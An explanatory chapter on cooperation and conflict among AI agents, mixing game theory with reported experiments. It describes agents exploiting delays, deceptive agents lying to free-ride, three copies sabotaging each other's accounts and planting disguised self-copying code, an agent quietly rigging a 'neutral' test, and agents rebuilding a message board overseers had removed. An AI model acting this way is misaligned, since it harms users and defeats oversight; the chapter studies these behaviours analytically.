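In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. When the agents play repeatedly, δ is the weight each gives the next round relative to the current one. If the only reason to discount the future is that the game might end, δ is the chance of another round.

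Suppose both agents cooperate until one defects and then defect forever. Game theorists call this strategy the grim trigger. An agent that always cooperates expects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ 0.5. A defector gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so the threat deters defection if the agents expect at least one more round on average. If the chance of continuing is 70%, cooperation has an expected total of 10 and defection about 7.3.

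The threat is credible because, once both agents are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone. For the same reason, two agents that defect from the start are also in equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Milder retaliation sustains cooperation only if agents are more patient. Under tit-for-tat, an agent cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move. A partner that defects once and then cooperates again gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. Cooperating throughout is at least as good for the partner only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so δ must be at least two thirds.

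### When retaliation stops working

A known last round removes the threat. Suppose both agents know that they will play exactly ten rounds. Nothing can follow round ten, so both defect in it, just as in a single game. Since they will defect in round ten whatever happens, cooperating in round nine earns no reward later, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies back to round one. Agents that don't reason this far ahead may still cooperate for a while, but each would gain by being the first to stop.

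Cooperation can also break down because of noise. If each intended move has a 10% chance of turning into its opposite, two cooperators have an 81% chance (0.9²) of getting through one round without an apparent defection, but only a 12% chance of getting through ten. Under the grim trigger strategy, an agent defects forever once its partner appears to defect, so a single accident permanently ends cooperation.

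Noise also makes cooperation harder to sustain in the first place. On average, two agents that intend to cooperate now get 2.89 each per round and two that intend to defect get 1.29, a difference of 1.6. An agent that secretly switches to defection gains 1.52 at once, and cuts the chance that cooperation survives the round from 81% to 9%. Cooperating is at least as good when

0.72δ × 1.6/(1 − 0.81δ) ≥ 1.52,

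so δ must be at least about 0.64, up from 0.5. Agents can reduce the damage by forgiving some defections, but that also makes deliberate defection cheaper.

Retaliation is hardest when nobody knows who defected. If ten agents share a test server and each sees only the length of the queue, one of them can flood it without being identified. Another agent can retaliate only by flooding the queue itself, which also punishes the eight innocent agents. Accidents also become more common as the group grows. With ten agents and the same 10% error rate, everyone appears to cooperate in only 35% of rounds.

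### Slow replies

Delay weakens retaliation by letting a defector profit for longer. If a partner takes k rounds to respond, the defector gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in each round afterwards. The grim trigger then sustains cooperation only if δᵏ ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.5 with a delay of one round, as before, and at least 0.87 with a delay of five.

Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, tested the effect of delays on cooperation with pairs of agents running GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4. The agents played a version of the prisoner's dilemma for 60 simulated seconds and could change their move every second, but each change took effect only after a delay. The researchers mentioned the delay in the prompt and told each agent to maximise its own reward, but did not suggest exploiting the delay.

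Mutual cooperation was most common with no delay, fell sharply at delays of 5 or 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 or 20. Exploitation, where one agent defected while the other cooperated, followed the opposite pattern. In one trial with a 5-second delay, an agent noted that its partner "didn't retaliate against my defection", took this as a sign of patience, and defected again. This behavior counts as competition because the agent gained what its partner lost.

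The formula doesn't predict the recovery at long delays. Nishimoto and colleagues suggest that long delays also break up chains of retaliation. Their agents had agreeable personalities and often returned to cooperation soon after defecting. One agent's defection could set off a series of tit-for-tat exchanges when replies arrived within 5 or 10 seconds, but fewer such series could start when replies took 20 seconds. A simple simulated player produced a similar U-shaped curve. It usually copied its partner, and when it didn't, it was more likely to defect the longer the delay.

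This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. There were only ten trials for each delay, all with the same pair of personalities, and the curve was measured over the last 20 seconds of each trial. Both agents also had the same delay, so the experiment shows agents taking advantage of slow replies but doesn't test whether a fast agent would exploit a slower one.

### How messages strengthen what is already there

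Messages can repair some of the damage that noise does. An agent whose move went wrong can explain that it was an accident, and its partner can decide not to retaliate, though a deliberate defector can give the same explanation.

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had Gemma 3 agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each move had a 10% chance of flipping to the opposite move. The agents were told that each round had a 70% chance of leading to another, but every game lasted 30 rounds. Some agents had a neutral persona and were told only to maximise their payoff, some were benevolent, and some were told to deceive.

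In one game without messages, two neutral agents cooperated until one defected in round 6 to test the other. They then retaliated out of step, one returning to cooperation just as the other struck back, and both defected in every round from 20 to the end. In a game with messages, two neutral agents both defected in rounds 16 and 17, but one had written that it hoped to cooperate again, and both did so in round 18. Across the experiment, messages raised the chance from 9% to 22% that neutral agents would return to cooperation after mutual defection.

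Deceptive agents broke 84% of the promises to cooperate that they made in messages, compared with 1% for neutral agents and none for benevolent ones. A classifier trained on their written reasoning detected the lies no better than chance. The model's internal activations did distinguish planned lies from accidental defections, although the data included only 25 accidental defections.

Between two players, this deception didn't benefit the deceiver for long, because the victim could stop cooperating. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also simulated populations in which the types that earned more became more common. With messages, benevolent agents usually took over and deceptive agents died out. Without messages, the outcome was less predictable, and deceptive agents sometimes persisted.

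### Free-riding on a shared resource

The result reversed when four agents shared a resource. In each round, every agent could either harvest apples or clean up waste. The harvesters split the apples equally, and the cleaners got nothing. Waste grew by 8 units a round and each cleaner removed 4, so at least two agents had to clean on average to stop it from building up and eventually destroying the harvest. (GovSim, a simulation from 2024, was an early test of whether language-model agents could share a resource without exhausting it.)

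When one deceptive agent joined three benevolent ones, messages nearly doubled its payoff. The table shows average payoffs per round.

| | Deceptive agent | Each benevolent agent | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without messages | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| With messages | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |

Deceptive agents claimed to be cleaning in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. The other agents cleaned more often when there were messages, so the group produced more apples, and the deceptive agent took most of the benefit. Anyone who looked only at the group total would have concluded that communication helped.

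Leaving the cleaning to others is free-riding. The deceptive agent also made false claims that kept the others cleaning while it took apples they could have harvested. This is competition, because the agent gained partly from their loss.

Each agent could see what every other agent had done in earlier rounds, so the others had enough evidence, but they had no way to punish a single agent. In the two-player game, an agent could stop cooperating with the partner that had cheated it, but here an agent that stopped cleaning would have hurt everyone. Tirapongprasert and colleagues add that in a public channel no particular agent is responsible for confronting a cheat. These agents could only talk, whereas a binding contract or a mediator could penalize only the cheat.

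Honest groups also had trouble. In a group of one neutral and three benevolent agents, messages lowered the total from 9.19 to 8.67 because so many agents cleaned that some apples went unharvested. Better timing would have fixed this miscoordination.

All these results come from one fairly small model, and the deceptive agents were following instructions to deceive. The experiment shows how much damage a deceptive peer can do in a group that can't exclude it, but not how often an ordinary agent becomes deceptive.

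### Survival pressure

*The Energy Society* tested whether agents turn on each other when their survival is at stake, using five small models in simulated economies lasting up to 30 rounds. Agents used energy for every token they generated and gained it by answering questions correctly. An agent that ran out of energy was switched off until another agent donated some. Each agent had to maximise its own energy in the competitive version and the whole group's energy in the cooperative version.

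If several agents answered the same question correctly, they split the reward, so it was usually better to choose different questions. The agents could discuss their plans before choosing. The table shows the average number of collisions per run. A collision means more than one agent chose the same question.

| Condition | Own energy | Group energy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 12.8 | 8.6 |
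| Half as many questions | 17.2 | 10.0 |
| No discussion | 21.0 | 21.4 |
| Lower token costs for larger models | 19.2 | 20.0 |

Without discussion, agents collided equally often whether their goal was to help the group or to gain energy for themselves. Those collisions look like miscoordination, because even agents with the group goal got in each other's way. In the standard version and the version with half as many questions, agents collided more often when each pursued its own energy. Competition may explain some of that difference, but there were only five runs for each condition, and self-interested agents may have been less attentive to advice.

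The last row counts against the idea that survival pressure alone causes clashes. With lower token costs, no agent ran out of energy, yet collisions increased and were about equally common under both goals. One reason for the increase is that all five agents stayed active to the end, which gave them more chances to collide.

The agents' goals had a clearer effect on generosity. In the standard competitive version, no agent donated energy. In the cooperative version, one agent spent 29% of its turns on donations, mostly to revive larger models that then used up the energy quickly. The donor sometimes ran out of energy as a result.

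The sabotage mentioned earlier was rare, although an agent could make a question worthless to everyone by spending only 10 energy. Only one agent did this, four times in five runs, and only when pursuing its own energy. The debaters that Ma and colleagues threatened with removal behaved much worse, but they had been told that only one of them could win, whereas an agent in the energy economy could survive without eliminating anyone.

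## Stand-alone agents and how they come into conflict

In the energy economy, agents that couldn't discuss their plans collided about equally often whether they wanted energy for themselves or for the group. Stand-alone agents can never discuss their plans. Each chooses alone and learns what the others did, if at all, only from changes in the environment. This is good enough for many jobs, and it requires no messages or controller.

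### When agents can ignore one another

Uncoordinated action works well when no agent's result depends on what the others do. Searching for security flaws nearly meets this condition. Anthropic often assigns separate agents to separate parts of a program, because an agent that misses a flaw in one part doesn't hinder the search in another. The company compared this method with a group of 45 agents that shared a forum. In the core directories, where the separate agents had to look, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Working separately is much riskier when tasks depend more on each other, as the earlier experiment with pairs of programming tasks showed.

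Agents can also ignore one another when they have plenty of whatever they share. Suppose n jobs are waiting, and servers A and B can complete a and b jobs a round for the remaining h rounds. Together the servers could complete min(n, h(a + b)) jobs. If every agent chooses A, the group completes only min(n, ha), so it loses

G = min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha).

With nine jobs, one round left and capacities of six and two, the loss is 8 − 6 = 2 jobs. There is no loss with six jobs, or with nine jobs and two rounds, because A can complete them all. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* describes a test of these cases with Claude Haiku 5.5. Every agent chose A every time, and the losses matched the formula exactly. Always choosing A can therefore be harmless for months and then lead to lost jobs when demand exceeds the server's capacity, even though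 no agent has changed its behaviour.

### Pigou's two roads

A classic model of how independent choices can produce a poor collective result goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Two roads connect the same two towns. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road is shorter but gets congested, taking x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it. There are so many drivers that no single driver noticeably affects x.

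The narrow road never takes more than an hour, so no driver can lose by choosing it. If everyone does, x = 1 and everyone spends an hour on the road. Nobody can save time by switching to the wide road, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose that someone assigns drivers to roads. The average travel time is

T(x) = x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1,

which is lowest at x = ½, where it equals 0.75. Half the drivers then spend half an hour on the narrow road, and the rest spend an hour on the wide one. Selfish choice makes the average 1 instead, and it doesn't even benefit anyone, because the drivers on the wide road would have spent an hour either way.

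The loss arises because drivers ignore the delay they cause. When a share x is on the narrow road, a driver who joins it spends x hours there and adds another x hours in total to everyone else's journeys. The full cost is 2x, but the driver counts only x. At x = ½ the full cost is 1, the same as on the wide road, so moving more drivers to the narrow road would save nothing. (A toll equal to the delay would make selfish drivers stop there too.)

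The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Here it is 1/0.75, or 4/3. A value of 1 would mean that the group loses nothing by letting everyone choose alone. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in "How Bad Is Selfish Routing?" (2002) that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 in any road network where each road's travel time rises in a straight line with its traffic.

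Computer systems often slow down more abruptly than that. If the narrow road took x¹⁰ hours, the best split would put about 79% of drivers on it and cut the average trip to 0.28 hours. Selfish drivers would still all take the narrow road and spend an hour each, so the price of anarchy would be about 3.5.

A driver on Pigou's narrow road gains from the shorter route and delays other drivers as a side effect, so the drivers harm one another without quite competing in the sense used here.

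### The tragedy of the commons

Unlike Pigou's drivers, who choose a route, the users of a commons choose how much to take. In "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin described herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal gets the whole benefit, but all the herders share the damage to the grass. Each therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

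A shared server can work in the same way. Suppose each of n agents chooses how much load to put on it, and each unit of load is worth 15 minus the total load. If the other agents' loads add up to Y, an agent with a load of x gets

x(15 − x − Y),

which is highest when x = (15 − Y)/2. When all n agents choose in this way, each has a load of 15/(n + 1). The group as a whole would do best with a total load of 7.5, which gives a total payoff of 56.25 however many agents share it.

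| Agents | Total load at equilibrium | Total payoff at equilibrium | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 13.6 | 18.6 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 14.9 | 2.2 | 25.5 |

These payoffs are gains rather than costs, so the price of anarchy is the best total divided by the equilibrium total. Two agents lose little by acting independently, but a hundred lose nearly all of the possible gain, because each bears only a tiny part of the damage it does. The loss on a real pasture can be even greater because overgrazed grass may not grow back, unlike a congested road, which clears when traffic thins out.

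Anthropic's job queue resembles this example. Its agents wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In the run with 2.4 million requests, 117 jobs were accepted, or about one for every 20,500 requests. Asking more often presumably improved an agent's chance of getting the next slot, in which case no agent could gain by slowing down alone. However, the system's limited capacity may partly explain why so few jobs were accepted, and the figures come from one run.

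### Why identical agents collide

Agents can get in one another's way without taking too much. Suppose two agents each pick one of ten tasks without consulting each other. If both pick at random, they choose the same task 10% of the time. If both pick the same favourite 80% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among the other nine, the chance of a collision is

0.8² + 9 × (0.2/9)² ≈ 0.64.

If the agents have different favourites but are otherwise the same, the chance of a collision drops to about 0.04. Each agent is just as predictable as before, so the shared favourite causes the extra collisions.

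Copies of one model tend to have the same preferences, especially when their contexts are alike. For example, 18 of the 30 game builders chose the same name. When Anthropic ran a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When it asked each agent in another group to make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could communicate, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

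Similarity between agents helps when their choices need to match. If two copies both favour dictionaries, a function written by one will fit a screen built by the other without any messages between them. But the same similarity does harm when agents should make different choices, such as when they divide up tasks or spread their jobs over several servers.

Similarity between agents also makes them more likely to fail all at once. When ten agents each have a 10% chance of making a certain bad decision, all ten will make it in one run in ten billion if they decide independently, and in one run in ten if they always decide alike. Anthropic expects agents outside its experiments to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models.

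### A recovered server that everyone chose

The experiments in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* measured the harm this sameness causes. Sixteen agents each had one job to complete within four rounds. In every round, an agent with an unfinished job could send it to server A or server B, or wait. The agents couldn't see one another's current choices, and each had instructions to complete only its own job.

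In a version with no breakdowns, server A could complete six jobs a round and server B could complete two, and the agents saw accurate counts of the requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, all 16 agents chose A first. The ten that failed all reacted to the counts in the same way, by switching to B, and the eight that still had jobs then all went back to A. When the researchers hid the counts, agents that failed mostly tried A again, and the groups finished sooner.

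In the main experiment, A had broken down and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable. The researchers controlled the early rounds so that nine jobs remained with one round to go, and showed all nine agents a record of a successful request to A. Eight jobs could have succeeded, for example if seven agents had chosen A and two had chosen B. With four of the five models, all or nearly all valid requests went to A, and the groups completed about six jobs. Groups running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 on average.

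Self-interest doesn't explain these results. If eight agents choose A, the ninth has a 6 in 9 chance of success there but is certain to succeed at B, so everyone choosing A is not a Nash equilibrium. In one equilibrium, each agent chooses A with a probability of 0.81, and the group completes 7.3 jobs on average. The agents completed fewer, so the price of anarchy, which assumes an equilibrium, accounts for only part of the loss.

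Not knowing how many others were left can't fully explain this either, because Claude Haiku 5.5 agents all still chose A when the researchers told them that nine remained. Agents that all receive the same fact can still make the same choice, because they all respond to it in the same way.

The researchers then added the random numbers mentioned earlier, which ranged from 0 to 1, but gave no instruction to use them. The table shows the average number of jobs completed out of eight.

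| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Giving agents different numbers clearly helped two of the four models. In a related test, Sol agents never chose B when their number was below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. When the whole group shares one number, agents following such a rule are all on the same side of the threshold, which explains why some Sol groups sent most of their jobs to the small server. Sol agents chose A almost equally often with shared and different numbers (160 and 158 times out of 216), so the improvement came from how the choices were spread across groups.

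Random numbers can lead agents to make different choices only if the agents use them. In these tests, Haiku agents did so only when the prompt contained an explicit rule, such as choosing B if the number was below 0.22. Without such a rule, they chose A whatever their number was. Luna's small gain may be due to chance.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

No agent in the server experiments was trying to stop another from succeeding, but at least one was in Anthropic's code-migration experiment, where three copies of a Claude model had to convert one program into different languages.

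Each copy had its own virtual machine. A fourth, shared machine held the server-side program, written in Python. The target languages were Rust, Go and TypeScript. At first, no copy knew that the others existed, and each could remove the others' access to the shared machine. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

The agents first interfered with one another through ordinary work, because an agent that put its own version into service disrupted the other two. Whichever model they ran on, the agents soon took this interference to be deliberate. They began to protect their own work and sabotage the others'. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs and planted harmful code that was made to look like a rival's and could in some cases copy itself.

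Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

| Ending | What it means |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out |
| Passivity | All agents but one refuse to continue |
| Truce | All the agents agree to stand down or to settle the matter in another way |
| Not settled | The conflict is still going on after four hours |

With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Sonnet 5 had the next-highest share of truces, according to *Notes on Patterns and Problems in Emerging Multiagent*, a summary on the forum LessWrong. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. With Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, most conflicts were over within two hours. Some agents also gave up and refused to escalate further.

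In many of the truces, the agents left apologies in shared files, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. By then they were peers rather than stand-alone agents.

Other truces look less satisfactory. In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to compare the application's performance in each language and keep the version that performed best. In one case, the Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents lost and gave up their versions. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that, because of the agents' agreement, two of the three users lost what they had asked for. The Rust agent was arguably still competing, though more peacefully, since it gained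 control of the code that the others gave up.

According to the same essay, the 98% figure is not a reliable estimate of what happens in practice, because the researchers created the conflict and supplied the access rights that made lockouts possible. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but the experiment can show only how such a conflict develops once it has begun, and only among copies of the same Claude model.

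### Mistaken hostile intent

An agent that finds its work has been undone has to guess why. Suppose it considers three explanations, with the invented probabilities below. It can update these probabilities by multiplying each one by the chance of seeing the damage if that explanation were true, then scaling the results to add up to 100%.

| Explanation | Initial probability | Chance of the damage | Updated probability |
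|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteur | 10% | 90% | 23% |
| Colleague with conflicting instructions | 30% | 90% | 69% |
| Technical fault | 60% | 5% | 8% |

The damage raises the probability of a saboteur, but a colleague is still three times as likely. If the agent never considers the colleague, only the saboteur and the fault remain, and the probability it assigns to a saboteur rises to 75%. In the earlier game about locking a partner out, attacking was the better choice whenever the agent thought an attack on itself was more likely than not. Leaving out one innocent explanation therefore puts the agent above that threshold.

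Suspicion can also create evidence that seems to confirm it. If A disables B's account in what it believes is self-defence, B has suffered a real attack, and its response will look to A like more sabotage.

Mistaken suspicion wasn't the only cause. One Mythos Preview agent noted that locking the others out would be "potentially harmful to real colleagues" but still weighed it against an endless fight that would make the system unusable. The three instructions remain incompatible even when an agent recognises the others as colleagues, but it then has a reason to ask the users which language they want, which would be pointless if the others were intruders.

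Anderson expects conflicts like this to become more common if developers train agents more aggressively with rewards. An overeager agent could turn a subtle mistake in its instructions into a conflict, even in a group that is supposed to cooperate.

### Why capable models used force and made peace

The Mythos models often locked rivals out before they resolved a conflict productively. In some episodes, one agent won by force, then reversed the lockout, and the group ended with a truce. Anthropic's chart counts these episodes as truces, so the 98% for Mythos 5 includes some in which an agent first used force.

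A model can both use force and make a truce because the two depend on different abilities. Locking others out takes technical skill, and a more skilled agent can do it sooner. A truce requires an agent to work out what the others are trying to do and how they will respond. Anthropic thinks Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals. A model that is good at both may lock its rivals out quickly and only later realise what they were trying to do. Being in control might also make a truce easier, since the agent no longer risks losing its work while it negotiates, but the experiment didn't test this.

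Sonnet 5 reached truces more often than Mythos Preview, which comes from a more powerful line of models, so greater capability doesn't guarantee more truces. A company with agents on a live system also can't judge a conflict by its final outcome alone, because a ten-minute lockout can interrupt a service or destroy work even if the agent apologises afterwards.

### Do open environments select for agents that seize resources?

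If force pays, agents that use it might become more common even though nobody intends it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a general argument of this kind. Applied to an open environment, where anyone can add agents and no one controls them all, it runs as follows:

1. Agents differ in how readily they seize resources.
2. Agents that seize more resources survive longer or leave more copies.
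3. New agents resemble the agents they copy or build on.
4. Therefore, agents that seize resources become more common.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Let z measure how readily an agent seizes resources and w the number of copies it leaves, with averages z̄ and w̄. If the copies are exact, an equation due to George Price gives the change in the average from one generation to the next:

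Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

When agents with a higher z tend to leave more copies, the covariance is positive and the average z rises. If 1% of agents seize resources and each leaves just 10% more copies than the others do, they become the majority after 49 generations. Hendrycks notes that software generations can be extremely short. The agents don't need to want to spread, just as a lion that kills a rival's cubs doesn't need to intend to pass on its genes.

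Hendrycks expects agents to vary because users will adapt them for different purposes. This premise is weakest when many agents are copies of one model, as in the code-migration experiment. Selection cannot operate if the agents are all alike. But copies can still differ in their instructions and stored notes, and successful instructions can spread without any change to the model.

The premise about copying is easier to accept, because developers reuse designs and training data, and agents can imitate one another. Anderson adds that accounts of the attack on Hugging Face will almost certainly end up in future models' training data, but doesn't expect this to have a large effect.

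Most of the disagreement is about whether agents that seize resources leave more copies. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. People choose which systems to keep and can favor docile and obedient ones, as breeders do with animals. In the example above, if owners shut down a fifth of the agents that seize resources in each generation, those agents' advantage of 1.1 becomes 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and their share shrinks. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion only for AIs that have "gone feral" and reproduce without human direction.

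Domestication protects an agent's owner better than it protects anyone else. A company will probably get rid of an agent that seizes the company's own servers, but it may willingly keep one that takes more than its share of a public service, as long as the harm falls on others. Selecting agents for obedience to their owners doesn't prevent this, and in an open environment no owner can shut down another's agent.

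*AI and Evolution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects that what an agent cares about is different from what makes it spread. An agent that cares about people can spread as fast as a selfish one if people prefer to copy helpful agents. The post considers the reply that a selfish agent has more options, because it can help when that benefits it and cheat when it doesn't. But such an agent would need to be patient and deceptive, and people might remove it before it became good at either.

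However, people can remove only the behaviour they detect. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI cleared the agents' original message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. Anderson argues that any process that removes some groups and misses others will favour those that are persistent and well hidden. The case only partly supports this argument, because the group kept to the modest goal of getting the answers to its tests.

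The evolving populations of Gemma 3 agents described earlier offer some indirect evidence. Stand-alone agents normally don't exchange messages, and in the populations without messages, deceptive agents sometimes persisted. Even this result is much weaker than the steady takeover expected from the argument.

### Cooperation without messages

Agents that can't talk may still cooperate more than they would at equilibrium. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), two agents running Gemini Pro played the game from the server example, in which each unit of load is worth 15 minus the total load. The agents exchanged no messages, but each could see the other's moves in earlier rounds.

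Both began with the equilibrium load of 5, which gave each a payoff of 25. Agent 1 then cut its load to 4. This lowered its own payoff to 24 and raised agent 2's to 30, so for that round agent 2 was the only one to benefit. Agent 1 went on to cut its load to 3.75, and agent 2 came down to 4. By round five both had a load of 3.75, the best joint result, and a payoff of 28.1. (Between firms that sell to the public, the same restraint would raise prices, and outsiders would call it collusion.)

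They also retaliated against a higher load and eased off once it was lowered. In round six the researchers made one player raise its load to 5.625, and the second responded by raising its own to 5. When the first then dropped to 2.5, the second went back to 3.75.

The result depends heavily on the instructions. In a related game, where agents bid for shares of a resource, those given the cooperative prompt were told that everyone would gain if all of them bid less, and were advised to start with a low bid as a signal and punish anyone who took advantage. Agents told to seek the highest payoff in only the current round moved to the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to seek the highest total over many rounds, with no hint about cooperation, changed their choices slowly, and the outcome depended on where they had started. The study therefore shows that agents can cooperate without communicating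 once someone has pointed out the benefit, but it does not show that they usually will.

Cooperation also faded as the last round approached, and it broke down when one agent valued the resource much more than the other. In larger groups, it also failed if the agents saw only the total load instead of each agent's choice. An agent can work out its own payoff from the total alone, but Yao and colleagues found that agents with only this information behaved erratically and didn't reach the best joint result. Agents that share a server with strangers often see only the total, since the length of a queue doesn't show who is filling it.

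## The three structures compared on the same tasks

Many of the experiments described so far tested one structure at a time, each with its own tasks and models. A fair comparison keeps the task, the model and the budget the same and changes only who decides and who communicates with whom. Researchers have run several comparisons of roughly this kind, and the best structure depended on the task.

### Results on six kinds of task

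Kim and colleagues published the largest comparison in December 2025 and later revised it. They tested five arrangements: one agent alone, an orchestrated group, peers that debate, a hybrid, and independent agents whose answers a program simply joins. They ran each arrangement with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, making 260 combinations in total. All the arrangements had the same tools, instructions and average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so an agent in a group had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

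| Task | Single agent's success rate | Orchestrated group | Peers | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate. For example, orchestration raised success in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, a gain of 80.8%. On the sixth set of tasks, done at a computer's command line, independent agents did 1.7% better than a single agent and orchestrated groups did 19.2% worse. The average change across all groups and tasks was −0.3%.

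Financial questions let agents collect different kinds of information in parallel, but crafting an item doesn't divide in this way. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the ingredients into place and made the item. An orchestrated group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent had useful work. The group took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Because their token budgets were equal, the group had roughly 170 reasoning tokens per turn instead of 670.

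Success depended much more on the task than on whether the agents had a controller or worked as peers. In the table, the success rates of orchestrated groups and peers differ by at most about five percentage points. Independent agents did worse than both on every task listed.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts success from the model's ability, the number of tools and agents, and measures of coordination such as the number of messages. On combinations left out of the fitting, it explained about 37% of the variation in success rates (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler formula with only ability, tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the coordination measures added very little. The full formula was better at ranking, picking the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out combinations, compared with 20% for a random choice. But those combinations came from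 the same six sets of tasks, and the formula predicted success rates poorly on a set left out of the fitting.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The bug-fixing and crafting results fit this rule, but peer cooperation still brought a small gain on office work, where the single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time. Extra agents don't always help when a single agent does badly, either. Single agents did about equally badly at financial analysis and command-line tasks, but orchestration helped greatly with one and hurt the other. The term for this effect in the statistical model also stopped being reliable once Kim and colleagues allowed for similarities between results on the same set of tasks. The study covered only six sets of tasks, two of them with just 20 tasks each, so it is hard to generalise from.

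### Two measures of error amplification

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and orchestrated groups by a factor of 4.4. By another of their measures, which counts something different, amplification is only about 1.1 to 1.3.

The smaller figures compare how often tasks fail. If P is the share of tasks that succeed, the amplification is

(1 − P for the group) / (1 − P for the single agent).

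The figure of 17.2 can't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as single agents. Independent agents succeeded 37.0% of the time on average and single agents 46.6%, so they failed 63.0% and 53.4% of the time, a ratio of about 1.2. Even if the independent agents had failed every time, the ratio would have been only about 1.9.

The larger figures, drawn from records of what the agents did, estimate how much extra work arises as mistakes pass through the group. With a single agent set at 1, peers scored 7.8 and hybrids 5.1. Work wasted on errors can rise far more than the failure rate, because a mistake can waste a great deal of work on a task that the group still completes or that a single agent would have failed anyway.

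The larger measure is also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues estimated it for each arrangement as a whole, then applied that estimate to every set of tasks. In their formula, it had no reliable effect on success once the other measures of coordination were included. It supports the idea that checking by an orchestrator limits wasted work, but the smaller figures are a better guide to how often a group will fail.

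### How a mistake spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled how a false statement moves from agent to agent along a group's communication links. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the statement in round t. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

where the product covers every agent j whose messages i reads. β is the chance that one such agent passes the statement on, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it.

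They estimated β and δ with groups of five agents over five rounds, using a meaningless codeword in place of a real mistake so that its truth couldn't affect whether agents repeated it.

| Structure | β | δ | Share of agents repeating the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub with four workers | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| All agents linked | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

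A single link was least likely to pass on the codeword when all the agents were linked, but agents in that group received it from several others. An agent that reads one carrier has a 37% chance of picking up the codeword. With two carriers the chance is 1 − 0.63², or about 60%, and with four it is about 84%.

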